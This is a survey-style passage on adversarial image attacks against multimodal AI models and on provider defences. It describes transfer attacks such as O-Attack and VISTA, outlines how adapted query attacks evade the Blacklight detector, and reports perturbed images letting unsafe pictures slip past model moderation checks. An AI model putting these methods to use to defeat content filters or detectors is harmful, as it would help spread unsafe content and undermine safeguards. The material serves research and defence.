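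A multimodal model has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker usually chooses a target picture instead of a wrong label. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of a butterfly, using a photograph of a person in bed with cats as the target. Six commercial models then described the altered photograph as showing a person asleep among cats.

### CLIP as a surrogate

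The usual surrogate is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on a large collection of captioned pictures, so that each picture's list is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.

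The attacker changes the source picture so that CLIP's list for it moves towards the list for the target picture. In its simplest form, the task is:

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(t)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is CLIP's image encoder, x is the source, t is the target and δ is the perturbation. This method is similar to the usual one for impersonating a face (section 7), but the images can show anything.

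In an invented example with lists of only two numbers, the butterfly is at (1, 0) and the cats are at (0, 1). If the attack moves the butterfly to (0.6, 0.8), its similarity is 0.8 to the cats and 0.6 to the original butterfly. CLIP now treats it as more like the cats than the original butterfly, although the attack has changed no pixel value by more than ε.

This can affect other models because a multimodal model typically has its own picture encoder, which passes its output to a language model. If that output represents cats, the language model will write about cats. The encoder in many open models is CLIP or a close relative. The encoders of commercial models are secret, but they probably also learn from pictures paired with text, which would make CLIP a closer match than the ImageNet classifiers that earlier attackers used.

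An early test of a commercial chatbot was *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), by a team that included several researchers behind the momentum method. Its attack used an ensemble of surrogate models and random changes to the picture's frequencies. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reran the attack on recent models in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, and it succeeded on only 6% of pictures with GPT-5, 4% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

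### From random crops to late layers

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, the starting point for most later work. At each step, the attack crops the picture at random, enlarges the crop and moves its features, as computed by three CLIP models, closer to those of the target. Cropping serves the same purpose as random resizing (section 2).

The M-Attack paper's full title claims a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. With crops covering 10% to 90% of the picture, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o and 81% on Google's Gemini 2.0, but only 12% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

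FOA-Attack, from the same year, matches the features of small patches of the two pictures as well as their overall features. It also adjusts the weight of each surrogate during the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* introduced M-Attack-V2 in 2026, which uses several crops at every step, auxiliary targets and a fourth CLIP model.

MPCAttack uses surrogate models trained in different ways. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that an image made using only CLIP-type models overfits to what those models have in common. They add DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without captions, and InternVL3, an open multimodal model. The attack combines the features from all the surrogates, then alters the image to bring its combined features closer to the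 target's and further from the source's. It succeeded 88.0% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 67.6% for M-Attack, but only 8.2% of the time on Claude 3.5.

O-Attack, developed by Nie and colleagues, returns to M-Attack's three CLIP models but uses more of each one. Earlier attacks compared pictures only at the network's final layer. Nie and colleagues measured how similarly different layers arrange the same 1,000 captioned pictures, and found that some layers shortly before CLIP's last one resembled the layers of an open multimodal model more closely than the last one did.

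1. It compares features at several late layers. In the largest CLIP model, these are the last 15 picture layers and the last 5 text layers.
2. It switches off random parts of the surrogates at each step, a technique called dropout, and gradually raises the maximum share. The image then has to work on many slightly different versions of each model.
3. It scores the image on three surrogates and ten crops, which gives 30 similarities, and rewards a high average with little variation.

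The third part minimises this loss:

loss = −μ + λσ²

Here μ is the average of the 30 similarities, σ² is their variance and λ is the weight on the variance. A second term of the same form uses captions, and it rewards similarity to a description of the target and penalises similarity to a description of the source.

An image with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three surrogates has the same average as an image with 0.7 on each, but its variance is 0.08 rather than zero. The attack favors the second image, because an image that fails on one of three known models may well fail on an unknown one.

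Most of the improvement comes from how the attack uses the surrogates. With only one CLIP model, O-Attack averaged at least 60.0% on six commercial models, while FOA-Attack averaged 46.2% with three. Making an image takes about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. A version with three crops takes under 90 seconds and averages 71.7%.

### What O-Attack achieved

Nie and colleagues used the 1,000 released pictures from the 2017 contest (section 6) as sources and 1,000 everyday photographs from the MSCOCO collection as targets. They made every image without querying the models under attack. The last three columns give averages for six commercial models at different budgets.

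| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Six models, 16/255 | Six models, 12/255 | Six models, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 39.7% | 29.7% | 12.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 46.2% | 34.3% | 14.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 55.7% | 33.2% |
| MPCAttack | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 69.7% | 60.2% | 34.3% |
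| O-Attack | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% | 67.3% | 47.7% |

O-Attack's success rate averaged 77.1% across the ten commercial models in the main test. Among the 24 models of all kinds, it ranged from 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite to 95.5% on LLaVA v1.6, an older open model.

According to the appendix, the targets listed as "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1" in the main results are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so the 80.9% figure may not apply to Google's larger ones. The paper also lists one target as Grok 4.3 in some places and Grok 4.1 in others.

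The results at smaller budgets are less precise. Every success rate at 8/255 and 12/255 is a whole percentage, which suggests samples of about 100 pictures instead of 1,000. If so, the margin of error for a single model is up to about 10 percentage points. The drop from 81.4% to 47.7% is still much too large to be chance, so an attacker who needs a faint perturbation succeeds much less often.

O-Attack's perturbations at 16/255 have a root-mean-square size of about 11 steps. In Veerabadran and colleagues' tests (section 5), people generally recognised pictures with changes of up to 16 steps, so they would probably recognise most of O-Attack's pictures too, though Nie and colleagues did not test this with people. When magnified, the perturbations show outlines of objects from the target picture, and some models described the altered images as composite or digitally manipulated. A careful viewer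 might also notice the outlines.

### When do two descriptions match?

Nie and colleagues judge whether an attack has worked by asking the attacked model to describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. In the rating instructions, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 means a related theme but different content.

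Under this rule, unrelated pictures seldom get matching descriptions by chance. Two weak attacks in the same test, AnyAttack and COA, averaged only 2.1% and 0.6% on the ten commercial models.

The rule is more lenient about what remains of the original. Under it, the judge ignores fine details and accepts extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. In one example, the source was a motorboat and the target was sheep in a field. GPT-5.4 described three sheep looking out of a trailer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the sheep in a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Descriptions like these can count as successes even though they keep part of the original scene, but they would fail under a rule that allows no correct content to remain (section 1).

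How often an attack counts as successful depends heavily on the threshold. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count scores of 0.3 or more as successes, but they also report how their own attack, VISTA, performs under stricter rules.

| Minimum score | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

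They also had three people judge 300 of the models' replies without seeing the automatic verdicts. The majority agreed with the 0.3 rule on 93.7% of replies and counted 77.7% as successes, compared with 79.3% under the rule. This suggests that the automatic verdicts aren't arbitrary and that people also accept a fairly loose match. However, the raters compared the replies with the target, so the test doesn't show whether people would still see the original content in the altered pictures.

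Li and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful when the model's descriptions of the original and altered pictures are no longer similar. By this measure, MPCAttack succeeded on 99.2% of pictures with GPT-5 and 66.7% with Claude 3.5. But AnyAttack and COA, which reached 5% to 13% on the other three commercial models, reached 42.2% and 36.1% on Claude 3.5. Claude 3.5 may often change its description when any slight noise is added to a picture, so much of the 66.7% may have little to do with MPCAttack. Comparing two descriptions of the same unaltered picture would help to separate the attack's effect from changes that would occur anyway.

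*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests for error more directly. Its judge model receives the clean picture and the attacked model's replies, and checks whether the reply to the altered picture is still correct. The judge never receives the altered picture and is a different kind of model from the one under attack, so the perturbation can't mislead it.

### One attack, several results

Other teams have rerun M-Attack as a baseline for their own methods, so the attack has been measured several times at the same budget. The threshold for the test by Li and colleagues is taken from Nie and colleagues, who cite that test for the 0.5 rule.

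| Test | Model | Threshold | M-Attack's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.5 | 57.6% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.5 | 67.6% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 0.3 | 96% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 0.5 | 29.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Nie and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 42.8% |

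M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 90% in its inventors' test but 57.6% in another team's, so the fall from "over 90%" in the paper's title to 29.1% on GPT-5.4 doesn't measure how much OpenAI's models improved. GPT-5.4 does seem harder for M-Attack to fool than GPT-5, since the tests on both models used the 0.5 rule. But O-Attack reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4 with the same three surrogates.

The two results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are hard to reconcile. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the looser threshold, which should have produced more successes, yet they found a success rate of 9% where Nie and colleagues found 42.8%. Their sample was only 100 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8% to 16.2%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The wording of the request probably isn't the cause either, since four versions changed VISTA's success rate by at most three percentage points. Abdelnaby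 and Elmahallawy shrank their pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, which may explain the gap, but neither paper tests this. Until someone finds the cause, O-Attack's 81.6% on this model is less certain than a result from a sample of 1,000 would normally be.

### Finding the regions that matter

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed VISTA on the assumption that a surrogate may rely on different parts of a picture than the model under attack does. Their program covers parts of the source picture with grey patches and queries a multimodal model three times about each version. One query requests a neutral description, another tests whether the model detects the target content, and a third misleadingly suggests that content. With 40 patches and one description of the uncovered picture, this takes 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries. The program then uses eight surrogates to compute a perturbation concentrated on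 the regions that most influenced the replies.

The attacker can put these questions to the target or to Qwen3-VL, an open model running on their own computer. The table gives success rates at the 0.3 threshold.

| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, asking Qwen3-VL | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
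| VISTA, asking the target | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

VISTA offers no clear advantage on GPT-5 or Gemini, but a large one on Claude. Its success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19% without the information about regions. Its 121 queries per picture cost about 15 to 21 cents. AttackVLM, an older method that uses about 800 queries to refine its image, succeeded on at most 3% of pictures. The search methods in section 3 worked well with scores or labels, but AttackVLM's result suggests that free-text replies are harder to use for search.

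VISTA's success also depends heavily on the perturbation limit. At 8/255 it succeeded on 82% of pictures with GPT-5, 46% with Gemini and 5% with Claude. At 4/255 the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of their images by hand to the three companies' websites, without knowing how the sites would process them. They report 92% success overall, compared with an average of 79.3% through the programming interfaces. The higher rate may reflect which images they selected, but the test shows that many of those images still fool the models after an ordinary upload.

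### Questions, reasoning and moderation

Asking a model questions about the picture is a more practical test than comparing descriptions. Nie and colleagues did this with 300 source pictures from a collection that includes questions and human answers. On average, six commercial models scored 60.7% on the unaltered pictures and 16.1% after O-Attack. The score gives partial credit when a model's answer matches only some of the human answers. The drop shows that the models lost much of the original content, and it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of similarity.

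Having a model reason for longer before it answered did not reliably protect it. O-Attack succeeded on 64% of pictures when GPT-5.5 answered directly and on 70% when it used high reasoning effort. Nie and colleagues suggest that reasoning can amplify the error, but if they used about 100 pictures, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the six-point difference could easily be chance. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, extended reasoning lowered VISTA's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 64% to 60%. This is probably because the model reasons from what its picture encoder has extracted, and longer reasoning does not correct the encoder's output.

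The most serious results concern moderation. Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection for testing image-safety classifiers, belonged to a given unsafe category. They averaged the results across the categories of illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content.

| Model | Unsafe pictures detected, unaltered | Unsafe pictures detected after O-Attack |
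|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

Both models missed many unsafe pictures without any attack, as some of the older filters did (section 4). With the attack, they missed nearly all the rest. These are general-purpose models answering a question about one picture, so the figures don't show how often such pictures would get through a platform that also uses dedicated filters, user reports or human moderators. The result would have been stronger with a separate check that people still recognised the unsafe content in the altered pictures.

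### The newest models tested

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) covers the newest targets. With 1,000 pairs per model, its attack, IAU-FOA, averaged 66.7% across five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. These do not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

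MPCAttack averaged 45.2% on the same five models, compared with 64.6% on the ten commercial models that Nie and colleagues tested. Newer models may resist older attacks somewhat better, although the two tests may differ in other ways. On GPT-5.6 Luna, IAU-FOA reached 55.7%, compared with 25.0% for the better of the two older attacks. Its gains were much smaller on Claude Opus 5 (7.3 percentage points) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.9 points).

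The comparison used M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack as baselines but did not include O-Attack, so it does not independently confirm O-Attack's results. In all these studies, the team that reran the older attacks was also promoting a new one. Zhao and colleagues' criticism of unequal settings (section 2) applies here too. A test by a team with no attack of its own would be more convincing.

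## What can the provider of a service do about it?

A provider can return less information, refuse suspicious queries, clean each picture before classifying it, or train the model to resist attack. Each of these stops some attacks, but most also make the service worse for honest customers.

### Returning fewer scores and limiting requests

NES and SimBA need scores, because a small change to a picture affects a score long before it changes a label. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how much scores help an attacker. It reports attacks on ResNet-50 using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 4/255. The network labelled 76.5% of the unaltered photographs correctly. With up to 2,500 queries per photograph, Square Attack, which uses scores, reduced this to 5.2%, while HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, reduced it to 66.0%.

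Returning only labels therefore stops many attackers who are limited to a few thousand queries. It doesn't stop patient ones, since the Boundary Attack eventually finds very small changes that fool the classifier using labels alone (section 3). It also prevents customers from setting their own confidence thresholds.

A limit on requests has to be very strict to help. After only 200 queries per photograph, Square Attack had reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.6%, overturning about half of its correct answers. Few customers would accept a limit below 200 pictures, and an attacker could exceed it by using several accounts.

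Neither measure stops transfer attacks, because the attacker computes the image on their own computer and uploads it once, without needing the service's scores or a series of requests. O-Attack needed no queries to fool commercial multimodal models (section 8).

A provider can also return misleading scores. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, 2022) proposes adjusting the scores so that a search guided by them moves in the wrong direction. With this defence, a classifier of small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence. Chen reports no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. But Guo and colleagues point out that changing the scores does nothing against attacks that use only labels.

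### Recognising a series of near-identical uploads

Query attacks send many pictures that differ only slightly, which ordinary customers seldom do. A stateful detector records past uploads and looks for such a series. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel would be too slow. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) needed 23 minutes to compare one picture with a million others this way, so their system, Blacklight, stores a short fingerprint of each picture instead.

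1. It sorts the colour values into bands 50 steps wide, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It writes all the values in one long row and takes every run of 50 neighbouring values (20 for smaller pictures).
3. It adds a secret random value to each run and converts the result into a hash, a number from which nobody can practically work out the input.
4. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint.
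5. It compares this fingerprint with those of earlier uploads from all accounts, and rejects the picture if enough hashes match. In the usual setting, about half must match.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,479 such runs. Changing one value affects at most 50 of them, so a SimBA step that changes a single value will usually leave the fingerprint the same. An attacker can't work out which pixels to change to avoid a match, because they don't know the secret value.

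Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five query attacks on four classifiers. It detected most attacks within two to six queries and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. When the service rejected every flagged picture, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

They chose to reject pictures instead of blocking accounts because an attacker can open new accounts, and because an honest customer then loses only one reply to a false alarm. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that account blocking is weak. They attacked an earlier detector that keeps a separate record for each account and blocks the account after about 50 similar queries. Ordinary attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of small pictures. Square Attack needed two accounts on average, and even HopSkipJump needed only 21.

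Feng and colleagues then defeated Blacklight by using its rejections as information. When the service rejects a picture, the attacker learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. Their adapted version of NES first searches for the weakest random noise that the service usually accepts. It then sends probes with noise of that strength and replaces any that the service rejects. It chooses the size of each step in the same way. Stronger noise makes the gradient estimate rougher, but the attack still works.

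The table gives their results for Blacklight on ImageNet, with 100 pictures per attack and a budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Reply used | Goal | Success, original version | Success, adapted version | Queries, adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | Targeted | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | Scores | Untargeted | 0% | 84% | 173 |
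| SurFree | Label | Untargeted | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Targeted | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label | Targeted | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Untargeted | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

NES needed about as many queries as Ilyas and colleagues had needed against an undefended network, though the networks differ. At the $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries that Feng and colleagues cite, one image costs $11 to $16. Blacklight stopped at least half of the label-only attacks in the last three rows, so it works better when the service also withholds scores.

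A stricter setting gives only limited protection. In tests on small pictures, Feng and colleagues lowered the number of matching hashes Blacklight needs to reject a picture. It then wrongly rejected 0.9% of ordinary pictures, up from 0.2%, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. On a service with ten million uploads a day, that change would raise wrong rejections from 20,000 to 90,000 a day. The real number could be higher, because customers upload the same photograph twice or send successive frames of a video, and a test on separate pictures includes few such cases.

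They also tried other kinds of fingerprint, including one from Facebook, and a combination of Blacklight with a second detector. The best adapted attacks still succeeded at least 95% of the time. Another idea is to answer suspicious queries with random labels instead of rejecting them, so that the attacker doesn't know which queries the detector flagged. But an honest customer who uploads an unaltered picture twice could then get a wrong label.

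Detectors of this kind can't stop an image made entirely on surrogate models, because they have no earlier version to compare with a single upload. Both teams leave transfer attacks to other defences.

### Cleaning the picture

A provider can try to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. TSAIL's defence, which won the 2017 contest (section 6), worked this way. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team built it.

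They first trained a network to make each altered picture match its original pixel by pixel. This removed much of the noise but didn't help enough, because the classifier's layers amplified what remained. They therefore changed the training goal. If D is the denoiser, f gives the classifier's raw scores, x is the original and x′ is the altered picture, the denoiser learns to minimise

‖f(D(x′)) − f(x)‖₁

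This is the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's scores for the cleaned picture and those for the original. The cleaned picture no longer has to look like the original, as long as the classifier responds to both in the same way. In fact, the cleaned picture contained more pixel noise than the adversarial image.

The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 at a budget of 16/255. "Transferred images" are those made on another network.

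| Denoiser | Unaltered pictures | Transferred images | Images made on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 41.0% | 14.4% |
| Trained to match pixels | 75.3% | 55.7% | 13.8% |
| Trained to match scores | 76.2% | 72.2% | 69.2% |

The second denoiser reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures by only half a percentage point. For the contest, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four networks and averaged the networks' scores. Its entry placed first among 107 teams and ran faster than the next four entries.

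Liao and colleagues called the attacks in the last column white-box, but they acknowledged in a footnote that the attacks did not account for the denoiser. An attacker who has both networks can treat them as one and follow the gradient of J(f(D(x′)), y). In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) applied existing methods to the defended classifier and reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with a budget of only 4/255. Their targeted attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time.

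A commercial provider can keep its denoiser secret, which rules out this exact attack. But the contest entry also failed against a transfer attack a year later, when a trained generator with a larger budget fooled it on every picture (section 6).

### Cleaning at random

Secrecy also does little against query attacks if the cleaning is always the same, because the attacker measures how the whole service responds, including the cleaning step. Random cleaning makes these measurements unreliable. NES, for example, compares the scores of two very slightly different pictures, and the random variation can be larger than the difference in scores.

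The simplest version adds random noise to each upload. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the protection depends on how strong this noise is relative to the noise the attacker adds. An attacker can therefore respond by adding stronger noise, and the provider can't keep raising its own without damaging ordinary pictures.

PuriDefense divides each picture into patches and cleans each patch with a small network, called a purifier, chosen at random from a pool. With six purifiers and nine patches, there are 6⁹, or about ten million, possible combinations. PuriDefense cleans each patch only once, so a larger pool does not slow the service down.

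Guo and colleagues compared several defences on ResNet-50. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet under Square Attack, at a budget of 4/255.

| Defence | Unaltered pictures | After 200 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 37.6% | 5.2% |
| Fixed smoothing | 68.2% | 28.8% | 2.3% |
| One fixed purifier | 67.7% | 34.5% | 5.1% |
| Random noise | 64.7% | 62.3% | 60.1% |
| PuriDefense | 66.7% | 65.0% | 59.1% |
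| Adversarial training | 57.5% | 52.9% | 46.8% |

The two fixed cleaners gave no protection. PuriDefense and plain random noise did about equally well after 2,500 queries, so most of the benefit may come from randomness. PuriDefense was two percentage points more accurate on unaltered pictures.

In Guo and colleagues' results, their kind of purification lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 9.8 percentage points, although they write that it has no effect. A provider that labels a million photographs a day would make about 98,000 more errors daily, whether or not anyone attacked it. That many extra errors are hard to justify unless attacks are common or a single successful one does a lot of harm.

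The PuriDefense paper also reports a test on Google Cloud Vision, using one photograph of a dog. The Boundary Attack was allowed up to 2,500 queries and succeeded if "dog" was missing from the top five labels. Against Google's service alone, it found a successful image that looked almost identical to the original. When PuriDefense cleaned each picture before Google's service labelled it, the attack found no such image. Google was not involved in this arrangement. The test shows that the service was vulnerable without PuriDefense, but one photograph is too few to show how often PuriDefense would protect it, particularly since both the attack and the defence involve chance.

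### Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss J small on the training pictures. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(x′, y; θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's task from section 2, and the minimum outside is the provider's. No one can calculate the maximum exactly, so the training program approximates it by running an attack such as PGD against the current model on each batch of pictures. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes 11 backward passes through the network instead of one, which makes training a large model expensive.

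Unlike the other defences, adversarial training doesn't depend on how the attacker found the image, so it can also help against transfer. Liao and colleagues tested a version of Inception v3 trained partly on adversarial images from other networks. It classified 62.0% of their transferred images correctly at 16/255, compared with 41.0% for the ordinary version, and did no worse on unaltered pictures.

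Models trained to resist stronger attacks usually lose some accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into two parts:

error under attack = error on unaltered pictures + share of pictures that are right but within ε of a decision boundary

They illustrate the conflict between the two parts with an artificial example. Suppose each input is a point on a line, and the correct label switches between positive and negative at intervals of ε. A classifier that knows the intervals makes no errors on unaltered points. But every point is within ε of an interval with the other label, so an attacker can always succeed, and the error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its error under attack is also 50%.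 The example proves that a conflict can exist, but it doesn't show how large the conflict is in practice, because photographs of cats and dogs aren't packed together like this.

Their method, TRADES, lets the provider choose the balance. For two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1 and the sign of the score f(x) as the model's answer, the model learns to minimise the average of

φ(f(x) · y) + max φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ) over all x′ within ε of x

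The function φ is large for negative inputs and small for large positive ones. The first term therefore penalises wrong answers on unaltered pictures, and the second penalises altered versions whose score has a different sign from the original's. If f(x) is 2 and an attacker can reduce the score to −1, the product of the two scores is −2 and the penalty is high. If the attacker can only reduce it to 1.5, the product is 3 and the penalty is low. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness.

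An entry based on TRADES won the defence track of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, out of about 2,000 submissions. The mean change to an image needed to fool it, measured by L2 distance, was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up. The margin was clear, but few people would notice the difference in a picture.

In Guo and colleagues' comparison on larger photographs, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 57.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, 19 percentage points fewer than the ordinary network. (They also give the same model's accuracy as 64.0%, which would make the loss about 12 points.) Its accuracy fell to 46.8% under Square Attack, and a stronger attack might reduce this further.

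The budget (ε) in that test was 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 used in most attacks on multimodal models. A model trained to withstand changes of 4/255 may not withstand changes of 16/255, and the training doesn't cover rotations or pasted faces. Training with a larger ε would probably reduce accuracy further.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

When researchers designed attacks with the defence in mind, the denoiser's accuracy fell from about 70% to zero, and the success rate of attacks on Blacklight rose from zero to 100%. Athalye and Carlini needed only existing techniques to defeat the denoiser, while Feng and colleagues developed a new way to adapt existing query attacks for use against Blacklight. The original tests had shown only that the defences stopped attacks designed for undefended models.

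A provider can't avoid this problem by keeping its defence secret. Feng and colleagues' attack doesn't require knowing which detector the service uses, or whether it has one, because the program gets the information it needs from the rejections. Attackers can also identify a service's resizing method from its replies (section 4).

The attacks in the test should depend on the defence. Against a denoiser, the attacker should compute gradients through it. Against a detector, the attacker should learn from the rejections and use several accounts. Against random cleaning, the attacker should send the same picture repeatedly and average the replies, or optimise the image on a surrogate model with its own random cleaner. Guo and colleagues tested PuriDefense against standard versions of five query attacks, so its 59.1% accuracy is only an upper limit on its accuracy against a determined attacker.

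Random defences also give an attacker a new chance with each upload, which average accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose an altered picture gets past a content filter on 30% of attempts because the cleaning differs each time. An attacker who uploads it five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A stateful detector that rejects repeated uploads would prevent this, so random cleaning and stateful detection could work better together than separately. The combination would need testing against an attacker who knows about both.

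### Applying these defences to multimodal models

Multimodal models already return text without scores, but the attacks in section 8 still succeed because they rely mainly on transfer. Most of them also send no queries before the real attempt, so a detector would have little to detect. VISTA does send queries, and they should be easy to match because it sends each version of a picture three times with different questions. But ordinary users also ask chatbots several questions about the same picture, so a provider can't treat repetition alone as an attack. The attacker can also put VISTA's questions to an open model instead, which reduces success only slightly.

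That leaves cleaning the picture and training the picture encoder to resist attack. Either could help, because success rates drop sharply when the perturbation budget is halved (section 8). A cleaner that removed half of the perturbation's effect might therefore prevent many attacks, at least until attackers added a similar cleaner to their surrogates. Accuracy could also fall more than it would for a service that only labels objects, because customers ask multimodal models to read small print and charts, and cleaning may blur the detail this requires.

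## Do attackers outside research use such images, and do companies treat them as security flaws?

People do upload altered pictures to get banned content past filters. The ones that researchers have found are noisy, rotated or partly covered, so anyone can see they have been edited. No public record, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to document a criminal attacking a vision service with the faint, computed perturbations used in most research. Researchers disagree about how much this lack of records proves.

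### The case that real attackers use cheaper means

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and that could only be attacked with an altered input indistinguishable from the original, but they found no compelling example. They sorted attackers by the kinds of input each is free to submit.

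| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given original with an undetectable change | None found |
| A given original with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that has to pass both a face recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam pictures, malware |
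| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep changes to the video within a small ε. The field's favourite example is a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars, but an attacker has no reason to do this either, because putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes no expertise and works on every car. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind blows them over.

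An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it. GPT-5.5 missed 23.7% of unaltered unsafe pictures in one test (section 8). If its misses were independent, someone with five such pictures would have about a 74% chance (1 − 0.763⁵) of getting at least one past it. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best available defence for handwritten digits by drawing a line across each digit at a random angle. The defence had withstood many L∞ attacks, but the median line attack needed six queries.

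One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, took a partly different view in the same paper. He argued that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. Computed perturbations can have all three properties. They would also suit someone who wants to post a particular photograph, such as a compromising picture of a person they are harassing, and so can't use a different one.

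Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined what attackers do in practice. The team included researchers from Meta and the security companies Norton and Robust Intelligence. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 samples. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

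A 2021 contest provided similar evidence. Teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

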